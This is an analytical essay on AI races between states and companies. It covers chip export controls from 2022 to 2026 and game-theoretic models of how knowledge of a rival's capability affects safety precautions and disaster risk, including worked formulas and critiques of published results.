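# Knowing and misjudging a rival's progress in AI races

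## What rivals in an AI race can know about each other

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be first to build very capable AI, or to stay ahead once it exists. Most writers have the United States and China in mind. The side with the more capable AI is the leader and the other is the laggard, though neither may be sure which it is. Each side decides how much to spend and how many precautions to take based partly on what it believes about the other.

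*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which disaster is least likely when no team knows its own strength or its rivals' strength. A well-known Cold War case suggests instead that better knowledge of a rival can lead to calmer decisions. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. The United States enlarged its own missile force, though historians disagree about how much of the buildup the belief caused.

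Some of this conflict comes from the word "ignorance", which can mean having no idea how strong a rival is or being sure and wrong about it. It also matters what a side is ignorant of.

### What a state can know, and how it can be wrong

A state may want to know four things about a rival. The rival's capability is how well placed it is to build the technology, leaving aside how careful it chooses to be. Its compute is the computing power it has for training and running AI systems. Its intentions are what it wants from the race, what it would do if it won, and whether it sees itself as racing at all. Its safety practice is how much testing and precaution it puts in before finishing a system.

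An outsider can observe some parts of a rival's AI work far better than others. Sales records and the electricity that data centres use give evidence of its chips. Published models give evidence of capability, but with a delay, and a laboratory may keep a stronger system to itself. Safety practice is harder to observe because it consists mostly of work that staff do inside the laboratory before a release. Intentions are perhaps the hardest, because one act can have several motives. When Chinese officials hold up imports of American chips that Chinese companies want to buy, an observer in Washington could interpret this as confidence in Chinese chips or as fear of depending on American ones.

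An observer can know a rival's progress, be uncertain about it, or misperceive it. Suppose that a rival owns one million AI chips. An analyst who puts the number between 900,000 and 1.1 million knows roughly how many there are. An analyst who puts it anywhere between 300,000 and three million is uncertain, and is aware of it. An analyst who is convinced that the number is three million suffers from misperception, a confident false belief about a rival. An uncertain government has a reason to hedge or to pay for better intelligence, while a government that misperceives its rival sees no need to do either.

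The width of an outside government's estimated range for a rival's compute measures visibility, meaning how closely the government can estimate that compute. A narrow range can still be inaccurate, and a government relying on one will think it has good visibility.

### Safety, speed and three information cases

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team that skips some precautions finishes sooner, but its system is more likely to go wrong. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Suppose a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, and a weaker team with capability 0.5 chooses 0.5. The stronger team scores −0.1 and the weaker team scores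 0, so the weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is one half.

Two further numbers determine how tempting it is to cut corners on safety. One is the weight of capability, μ. The model draws each team's capability at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average, and a team that abandons all its precautions gains only one point, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, the average difference is a sixth of a point, so a modest cut can change who wins.

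The other number is enmity, *e*, which is how much worse a rival's safe victory is for a team than its own. A team's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*. A team with *e* = 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Each team's choices depend on what it expects the others to do, so the usual approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach one gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

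Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three cases. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They point out that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is, so they know little about their own chances. With private information, each team knows only its own capability and can match its precautions to it. With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the teams can respond to the gap between the first and the second. Armstrong and colleagues call the extra danger that knowledge brings an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

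The three cases differ only in what teams know about capability. In all of them, every team knows the level of enmity and the value of μ, and in equilibrium each correctly anticipates how the others will choose their safety levels. The model does not include compute. It also does not include false beliefs, since even a team with no information knows the range from which capabilities are drawn. None of the three cases therefore describes the Americans who believed in the missile gap.

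There are three views on how knowledge of the teams' strength affects the danger of a race. Armstrong and colleagues hold that a race generally becomes more dangerous as the teams learn how strong they and their rivals are. Other modellers, in work from 2023, hold that such knowledge usually lowers the risk, except in races with high decisiveness (*m*), where a small lead in performance almost surely wins. Scholars of misperception in international politics worry more about confident false beliefs, which can lead a state to arm against a threat that does not exist.

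### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Governments cannot measure a rival's capability directly, so they tend to measure its compute. Compute affects capability because developers train a large model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and a laboratory with more chips can train larger systems, try out more ideas and serve more users. Compute is also practical to measure because chips are physical objects. A few companies make the best ones and sell them in countable units, and the buyers put them in large buildings. American export policy relies on the link between compute and capability. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since October 2022 as part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models.

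Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one.

A rival's chip count is an unreliable measure of its progress, partly because better algorithms let engineers reach the same result with less computing, and shipping records don't show algorithms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Anyone who knew only how many chips DeepSeek had would have had to guess how capable a model its engineers could train with them.

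A laboratory can also train its model to imitate the answers of a stronger one, which generally costs much less than developing the same abilities from the start. American officials have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with American models, according to an AFP report of November 2026 on China Money Network. If they are right, Chinese models will look better than one would expect from China's computing power. But those laboratories might still be unable to surpass the models they copied, so an imitator's test scores can also mislead.

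A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it reads data from its memory and exchanges data with neighbouring chips, as well as on its peak speed. Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, so its H100e figure understates how useful it is for running finished models. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sets separate ceilings for processing power and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory. For Chinese chips, H100e figures overstate their usefulness for training. Poe Zhao, an analyst whom AFP interviewed, said that training on them usually takes more time and engineering, and the investor Stephen Wu expected Chinese companies to compensate by installing more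 of them, which would use more electricity.

A count of chips inside China also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres, a practice known as remote access. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," Wu told AFP; the chips could sit legally in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen logs in. The official count also misses smuggled chips. The technology outlet The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that intermediaries had taken apart abroad and brought into China, which Nvidia called far-fetched. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated that remote access and smuggling together provide nearly half of China's AI compute, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

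### Chip controls and import limits, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for AI. In response, Nvidia built the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, slowing the links between chips to below the legal limit. The Congressional Research Service gives the reduced speed as 400 gigabytes per second for both chips, while *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 300 for the H800. In October 2023 the department ended this workaround by regulating a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that she would control any chip redesigned to get around the limit "the very next day."

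Nvidia redesigned its chips again and announced the H20 in November 2023. American officials allowed its sale until the spring of 2025, when they began requiring a licence. In August 2025 they approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. By then the resistance came from Chinese officials, who raised security concerns about the H20 and in effect blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

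President Trump went further in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a stronger chip than any it had been free to sell in China since 2023. Under the rule of 15 January 2026, officials review each application for such exports instead of presuming they will refuse it. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the applicant must list any remote users in China. Chips that pass through the United States on their way to China also face a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

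American approvals were a poor guide to how many chips reached China. A congressional committee found that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*). But the Chinese government issued its own import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, with most of each company's allowance to remain outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These companies still wanted chips, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent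 had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that the controls permit.

Later that month American officials restricted remote access to advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on.

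China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The same day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling US$2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Some of Nvidia's distributors reportedly go beyond the new rule by refusing to supply anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has dropped a US$150 million deal for data-centre capacity in Indonesia. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

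## The case that knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues support their claim about knowledge with three formulas, one for each information case. Each gives the safety level that the winning team chooses in equilibrium, which can be used to calculate the average risk of disaster. As before, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and each team values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. There are *n* teams.

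### No information and private information

If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and it wins some races that it would have lost. Winning at safety level *s* is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the team gains *es* from each of these races. But in the races it would have won anyway, it raises the chance of disaster by ε without any benefit. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal.

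With no information, the teams have no reason to choose differently from one another, so they all pick the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team's capability could lie anywhere in a range of width μ, so a score that is higher by ε adds ε/μ to its chance of winning. The gain from the cut is therefore *es* × ε/μ and the loss is ε/*n*. These are equal when

*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is larger than *en*, the teams take full precautions. When *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is one half with two teams. It falls to one fifth with five teams, because a team that would rarely have won anyway loses little by being careless.

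With private information, a team can match its safety level to its own capability, *x*. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a stronger team always ends up with a higher score, so a team wins only if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The number of rivals it could pass with a small cut depends on how closely their scores bunch together. If stronger teams are also more careful, they spend part of their advantage on safety. Scores then lie closer together than capabilities do, and a small cut goes further. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

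*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with capability 0.6 chooses 0.3, and a team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8.

### Public information

With public information, everyone can see the gap, Δ, between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety, to somewhere below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking can pay only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as saying that *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions up to

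*s* = Δ/*e*

without giving the runner-up a reason to challenge it. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can take full precautions.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.4, which is 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The runner-up still limits how careful the leader can be, because it keeps its own safety level at 0.2 and would win if the leader were any more careful. In a near tie, the leader can take hardly any precautions without being overtaken.

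Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same rule when they extended the model.

### The risk of disaster in numbers

The risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over all possible winners. With no information, it is 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is less than *en*, and zero otherwise.

With private information, the strongest of the *n* teams wins, and its capability averages *n*μ/(*n* + 1). The risk is therefore 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1. If μ is above that, the risk is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ).

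With public information, the winner's safety depends on the gap, which averages μ/(*n* + 1). The risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is below *e*. Above that, the risk is higher by (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ), because a leader that already takes full precautions can't use a wider gap to become safer.

Armstrong and colleagues say that the danger grows with each step in knowledge, and it does for two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. With no information, both teams choose a safety level of 1 and there is no risk. With private information, the stronger team's capability averages 4/3 and its safety level is half its capability, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. With public information, the leader takes full precautions only if it is at least one point ahead, which happens in a quarter of races. In the rest, its safety level equals its lead, and the overall risk is 42%.

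When two teams race with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the safety level with no information is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. With private information, the stronger team's capability averages 1/3, and dividing by 1.5 gives an average safety level of 2/9, so the risk is 78%. With public information, the safety level is twice the gap, which averages 1/6, so the average safety level is 1/3 and the risk is 67%. This race is therefore safer when the teams know each other's strength than when each knows only its own.

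The table gives the risk for these two races and four others, always with two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0% | 67% | 2% |

### How far the formulas support the claim

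Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases "the more teams know about each others' capabilities (and about their own)". They repeated this in the 2016 journal version, adding that the results would be useful for policy if they held in more realistic models. But their formulas support only part of the claim.

No information is always the safest case. Armstrong and colleagues point this out from their graphs, and it also follows from the formulas. With no information, the risk is zero if μ is at least *en*, and the safety level is μ/(*en*) if μ is smaller. With public information, the average safety level can't exceed the average gap divided by *e*. That limit is μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), which is lower than μ/(*en*). With private information, the average can't exceed *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), which is also lower.

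Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity (*e*) and on the weight of capability (μ). At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the two are equally risky until μ reaches 1, however many teams there are, and private information is safer only above that, though Armstrong and colleagues write in the body of the paper that it is safer whenever enmity is at its maximum. If enmity is below 1, public information is safer whenever μ is no larger than *e*. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, it remains safer until μ reaches 5/3, where the risk is 27% either way. So for a given enmity, public information is safer than private information in the more dangerous races, where cutting corners helps a team most. Armstrong and colleagues do say that public information can be safer when μ and *e* are both low, which makes the lack of any qualification in their abstract more puzzling.

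The last row of the table shows the biggest difference. The two teams hardly mind which of them wins, yet with private information they still run a 67% risk. The risk starts with the weakest possible teams, which gain most from cutting precautions. Slightly stronger teams then cut their own precautions to stay ahead, and so on up the range. A team that took full precautions would lose to a weaker, less careful one. Public information nearly removes this risk because the weaker team can see that it is behind and is happy to let the stronger one win.

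### Close rivals and weak fields

When capability matters a great deal, private information is much safer than public information. According to Armstrong and colleagues, risk falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ when information is private but only 1/μ when it is public, where μ is the importance of capability and n is the number of teams.

With private information, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low. For such a team to win, it must be the strongest in the race, so every team must be weak. The chance that one team falls below a fixed level is proportional to 1/μ, and the chance that *n* independent teams all do is proportional to 1/μⁿ. With public information, even a very strong team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. The chance of this is proportional to 1/μ, because one close rival is enough.

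The difference in risk between public and private information grows with the number of teams. At *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the risk with two teams is 1.3% under private information and 9.7% under public information. With five teams, it is 0.5% and 22%. Having more teams makes it less likely that all are weak and more likely that two are close in strength. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams always increases the risk under no information or public information. Under private information, adding teams increases the risk when μ is low and reduces it when μ is high.

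This is the best argument for keeping a race between strong rivals opaque, and it seems to apply to two well-funded states that are nearly level. But it depends on a high μ, which means that talent and resources decide the race and skipping precautions saves little time. Nobody has measured μ for AI. Armstrong and colleagues think μ depends largely on the technology and that policy can hardly change it, except perhaps by steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little reward.

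### Information hazards

Bostrom had already described the general idea behind the result in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can do harm and explicitly leaves out harm from false information. Much of his list concerns an enemy or competitor who learns something useful. In the race model, knowledge can instead leave every team worse off, including the one that is ahead.

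The closest entry on his list is what he calls an unveiling hazard, where information undermines an arrangement that works only because nobody knows how it will turn out. People buy insurance because they don't know who will fall ill, and rich people may support a welfare state partly because their grandchildren might need it. In another of his examples, two players who can cooperate or cheat over many rounds may cooperate as long as they don't know when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

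Teams with no information are in a similar position. Each knows only that it has one chance in *n* of winning, and chooses its precautions on that basis. Once teams know their positions, two that are nearly level cut their precautions, because a tiny cut now decides the race. When teams are far apart, the leader can take more precautions, but only up to the point of complete safety. The parallel is loose, because the model has no agreement for the new knowledge to break up.

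Bostrom lists the harms of knowledge without weighing them against its benefits, and he warns that the dangers of ignorance are often greater. He also notes that the danger sometimes comes from having only partial information, and that the best response may then be to provide more. The nearly friendly teams in the table are an example. Each knows only its own strength, which is enough to make teams start cutting corners but not enough to show the weaker team that it should stand aside.

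### What the result depends on

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, with no role for luck once the teams have their capabilities. In a close race with public information, a tiny cut in safety is therefore enough to change the winner, which is why near ties are so dangerous in the model. Later modellers have relaxed this assumption, and the next section describes their results.

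They also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. The first team to finish counts as the winner, even if it was careless, and whatever the others build afterwards adds no risk. In reality, a team that has lost the race might carry on and finish its own system, perhaps with few precautions because it has less time to spare. The later models also change this assumption.

A further assumption is that the teams' beliefs about one another are true. In the public case they all have the same correct figure for every team. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states could reach such agreement about AI, which "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, and expect different parties to reach different conclusions about the balance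 of power. Two states might each be certain that they are ahead, which can't happen in any of the three cases. A later section covers such false beliefs.

Finally, the teams choose their safety levels only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a model could let these choices unfold over time, make information about capability fuzzy, or let enmity differ between teams. They think the simple model is enough to gain useful insights.

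The one-shot assumption matters a lot. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady but slower rate. Whenever the stronger company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. If the risk is high enough, the companies can restrain each other. Each keeps pace with safety research as long as the other does, and both race if either breaks away.

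Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company sees the other's progress only after a delay, since AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. A company can now speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. If the risk is low, mutual restraint fails however short the delay, and if it is high, restraint can survive any delay. If the risk is moderate, restraint is possible only when the delay is short enough, so secrecy makes a dangerous race more likely in their model. Armstrong and colleagues' work would suggest the opposite.

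Both results can be right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams learn how strong their rivals are, and so how much they must sacrifice to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the companies know they start level, but because of the delay they don't know whether a rival has sped up since. Someone who wants a safer race might reasonably want to keep rivals from knowing each other's strength while letting them see when one speeds up. That seems hard to do in practice, because a test that reveals a sudden burst of progress also reveals how capable the system is. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking companies, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

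### Secrecy and trust

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They expect outsiders to have only limited influence over this. They add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes agreements between teams harder to reach.

This footnote deserves more attention than it gets. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model, but several of the paper's proposals for reducing enmity would also tell the teams more about each other's strength. These include building trust between nations, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging teams into joint projects.

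Openness could still make a race safer if it reduced enmity enough. With two teams, enmity *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 33% with private information and 42% with public information. If opening up also cut enmity by about a quarter, to 0.76, the public risk would fall to 33% as well, cancelling out the harm from the extra knowledge in this race. At *e* = 0.5 it would be 23%. Whether openness would reduce enmity by that much is an empirical question that can't be determined from the model. Openness might even increase enmity, if what a state learns about its rival alarms it.

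Bova and colleagues examine a way of reducing enmity that doesn't depend on goodwill. Under a "windfall clause", developers promise in advance to give a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. A company then minds losing less, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes it also values. If the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies value donated money 40% less than money they keep, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625 by Bova and colleagues' formula. In the race with μ = 2 and public information, this lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 28%.

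They also looked at whether companies would abandon the clause once they knew each other's capabilities, as Bostrom's unveiling hazard might suggest. They found that companies would rarely want to withdraw, and that the range of clauses they would join is often wider with public information than with none. In this case at least, knowing each other's strength doesn't undo an agreement that makes the race safer.

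### A 2026 model of a moratorium

The claim that a race is safer when rivals don't know their relative strength has reappeared in work on whether states could agree to stop developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest. They conjecture that it would be stable under more conditions if states were less certain about who is ahead.

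In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose to pause or race. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* represents enmity. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let *C* exceed 1, so a state can lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from a safe victory. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ determines how sharply the lead decides the result.

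They find four possible situations. If *C* is very high, both states pause whatever the other does. If *C* is low, both race. In between, there can be a trust problem, in which each state would pause if it expected the other to. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

In their formulas, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a joint pause between level states is stable once *C* reaches about 1.6, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If one state leads by 0.2, the laggard will join a pause only if *C* is at least 3.6, because pausing would almost certainly mean losing. The leader would pause on its own at about 1.4, so whether a moratorium holds depends on the laggard, which races while the leader pauses when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6.

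Roussel and colleagues do show that a larger σ makes a moratorium easier. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the laggard in this example joins a pause once *C* is about 1.6. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in the formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. In effect σ measures how much luck affects the race, the reverse of decisiveness. Both states know σ and exactly how far apart they are. The result therefore doesn't cover cases where states are unsure of their relative strength.

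That claim appears only in their list of possible extensions. They propose adding a variable for each state's uncertainty about the gap, and conjecture, "in line with" Armstrong and colleagues, that more uncertainty would make a moratorium stable more often. They don't model the conjecture or offer separate evidence, so it is not independent support for the 2013 result.

The conjecture does hold in one simple case, where each state thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. With *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2 as before, a joint pause is stable under Roussel and colleagues' formulas once *C* reaches about 0.7, compared with 3.6 when the laggard knows its position. Neither state is sure that it is losing, so neither is desperate enough to race. This corresponds to the no-information case, which Armstrong and colleagues also find safest.

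However, a government that has trained or tested large models, or watched its companies do so, will know something about its own strength. If it is unsure about its rival's, it is closer to the private-information case. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show that private information can be more dangerous than public information, especially where enmity is moderate and cutting corners gives an advantage. Their work therefore doesn't justify the conjecture for such a government, and Roussel and colleagues would have to work out the private case in their own model to know whether the conjecture holds in that case.

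## The case that knowledge is usually safer unless small leads decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, so two teams that know they are nearly level can each take the lead by skipping one more precaution. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck to the race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023). They conclude that public information is usually safer than private information, and more dangerous only when a small lead in performance almost guarantees a win.

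### Adding luck to the race

Most of the model stays the same, except that the teams are two states and a team's score is called its performance. A state with performance *k*₁ now beats a rival with performance *k*₂ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever the states do. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

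Luck makes cutting corners less tempting, most clearly when two states are level and know it. If one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Each extra win is worth *es* to it, where *e* is enmity and *s* is the safety level both have chosen. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

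*s* = 2/(*em*),

up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.9, level rivals take full precautions as long as *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety level is 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.04 at *m* = 50. In the 2013 model it would be zero.

### Results for the three information cases

Without information, the safety level is *s* = μ/(2*e*[F(μ) − F(0)]), again capped at 1. F(*c*) is the chance that a state with capability *c* beats a rival of unknown capability when both take the same precautions, so the bracket is the difference between the strongest possible state's chance of winning and the weakest's. Without luck, this difference is 1 and the formula is the same as in 2013. Luck narrows the difference, which raises the safety level. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the risk of disaster without information is 20% if the better performer always wins and 5% if *m* = 6.

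They prove that risk rises with decisiveness under no information and private information, except where risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when a lead always wins than when the race is pure luck. In their simulations, risk under public information rises steeply, then falls slightly once *m* passes about 20. Having no information is never riskier than having private information, which agrees with the 2013 result. They find that private information is riskier than public information when decisiveness is low, and less risky when it is high. In their illustration, the order changes at about *m* = 6.

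A state that learns its rival's strength may find the rival far ahead or far behind, in which case neither state gains much from cutting precautions. But it may find that the two are close, which leads both to cut precautions sharply. The table shows the risk of disaster in the model when both states know the gap between them, with *e* = 0.9.

| Gap in capability | *m* = 3 | *m* = 6 | Higher score always wins |
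|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 0% |

Luck makes the biggest difference when rivals are evenly matched. At a gap of 0.5 and *m* = 6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.63 and the laggard 0.29, and the leader wins 72% of the time. The leader is more careful than it would be without luck, but the less careful laggard sometimes wins, so the danger stays roughly the same. At a gap of 1, luck slightly increases the danger because the laggard sometimes wins.

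Armstrong and colleagues found that public information is most dangerous when rivals are nearly tied, but this result depends on their assumption that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that public information becomes safer than private information as decisiveness falls, because level rivals who can see each other's progress quickly restore their precautions when luck begins to matter. They argue that most of the danger under private information comes from weak states that take risks because they suspect they are behind, and that these states respond more slowly.

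### Two problems with the comparison

The article includes a condition for public information to be riskier than private information when a lead always wins. The printed version, μ > ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*), does not follow from the 2013 formulas, although the two models should agree in this limit. With two teams and μ of at least *e* + 1, the 2013 risk is (*e* + 1)²/(3μ²) under private information and *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) under public information. The second is larger when

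μ > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*),

with a square where the article has a cube. At *e* = 0.5 the threshold is therefore 1.67 and not 2.42. The corrected condition applies only if *e* is no more than about 0.62, because above that the two risks become equal while μ is still below *e* + 1. At *e* = 0.9 they are equal at μ of about 1.44, the value in the main illustration. In that race, both risks approach 49.5% as decisiveness grows, so any extra danger from public information at high *m* eventually disappears.

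The other problem is more serious because it affects the main result. For private information, the article gives the safety level of a state with capability *x* as the integral of F(*c*)ᵉ over all *c* up to *x*, divided by F(*x*)ᵉ. This agrees with the 2013 formula when a lead always wins, but it appears to be wrong when luck matters. If μ is almost zero, the two states have practically the same capability and both know it, so the three information cases should give the same answer. With *e* = 1, the formula for no information and the condition for public information both give a safety level of 2/*m*, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39/*m*. At *m* = 6, it gives a risk of 77% when the risk should be 67%.

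The likely cause is that the formula treats luck as part of a rival's capability. As in the 2013 model, stronger states spend some of their advantage on safety, which narrows the gaps between states, so a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Differences due to luck don't shrink this way. A formula that shrinks both exaggerates what a state gains by cutting corners, and so makes private information look too dangerous.

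The private-information case can be solved numerically without the article's formula. In equilibrium, a state's safety level is the sum of two terms: its chance of winning divided by the rate at which that chance rises with performance, and (1 − *e*) times the average safety level of the rivals it might narrowly beat or lose to. For μ = 1.44, *e* = 0.9 and *m* = 6, the numerical solution gives a risk of roughly 35%. The article's formula gives 43%, almost the same as the 44% under public information, which explains why the order appears to change there. At *m* = 3, the risk is roughly 14% with private information and 18% with public information. Private information is therefore safer at both values of *m*, which contradicts the published result for this race.

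Lower decisiveness doesn't seem to favour openness in other races either. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, public information is 11 percentage points safer when a lead always wins, but at *m* = 10 the two risks are about the same, near 51%. Two races are too few for a full comparison, but they suggest that enmity and the weight of capability, which determined which information condition was safer in the 2013 model, still matter a great deal when luck also affects who wins. The claim that public knowledge is safer unless the race is highly decisive needs a new calculation before anyone relies on it.

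### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

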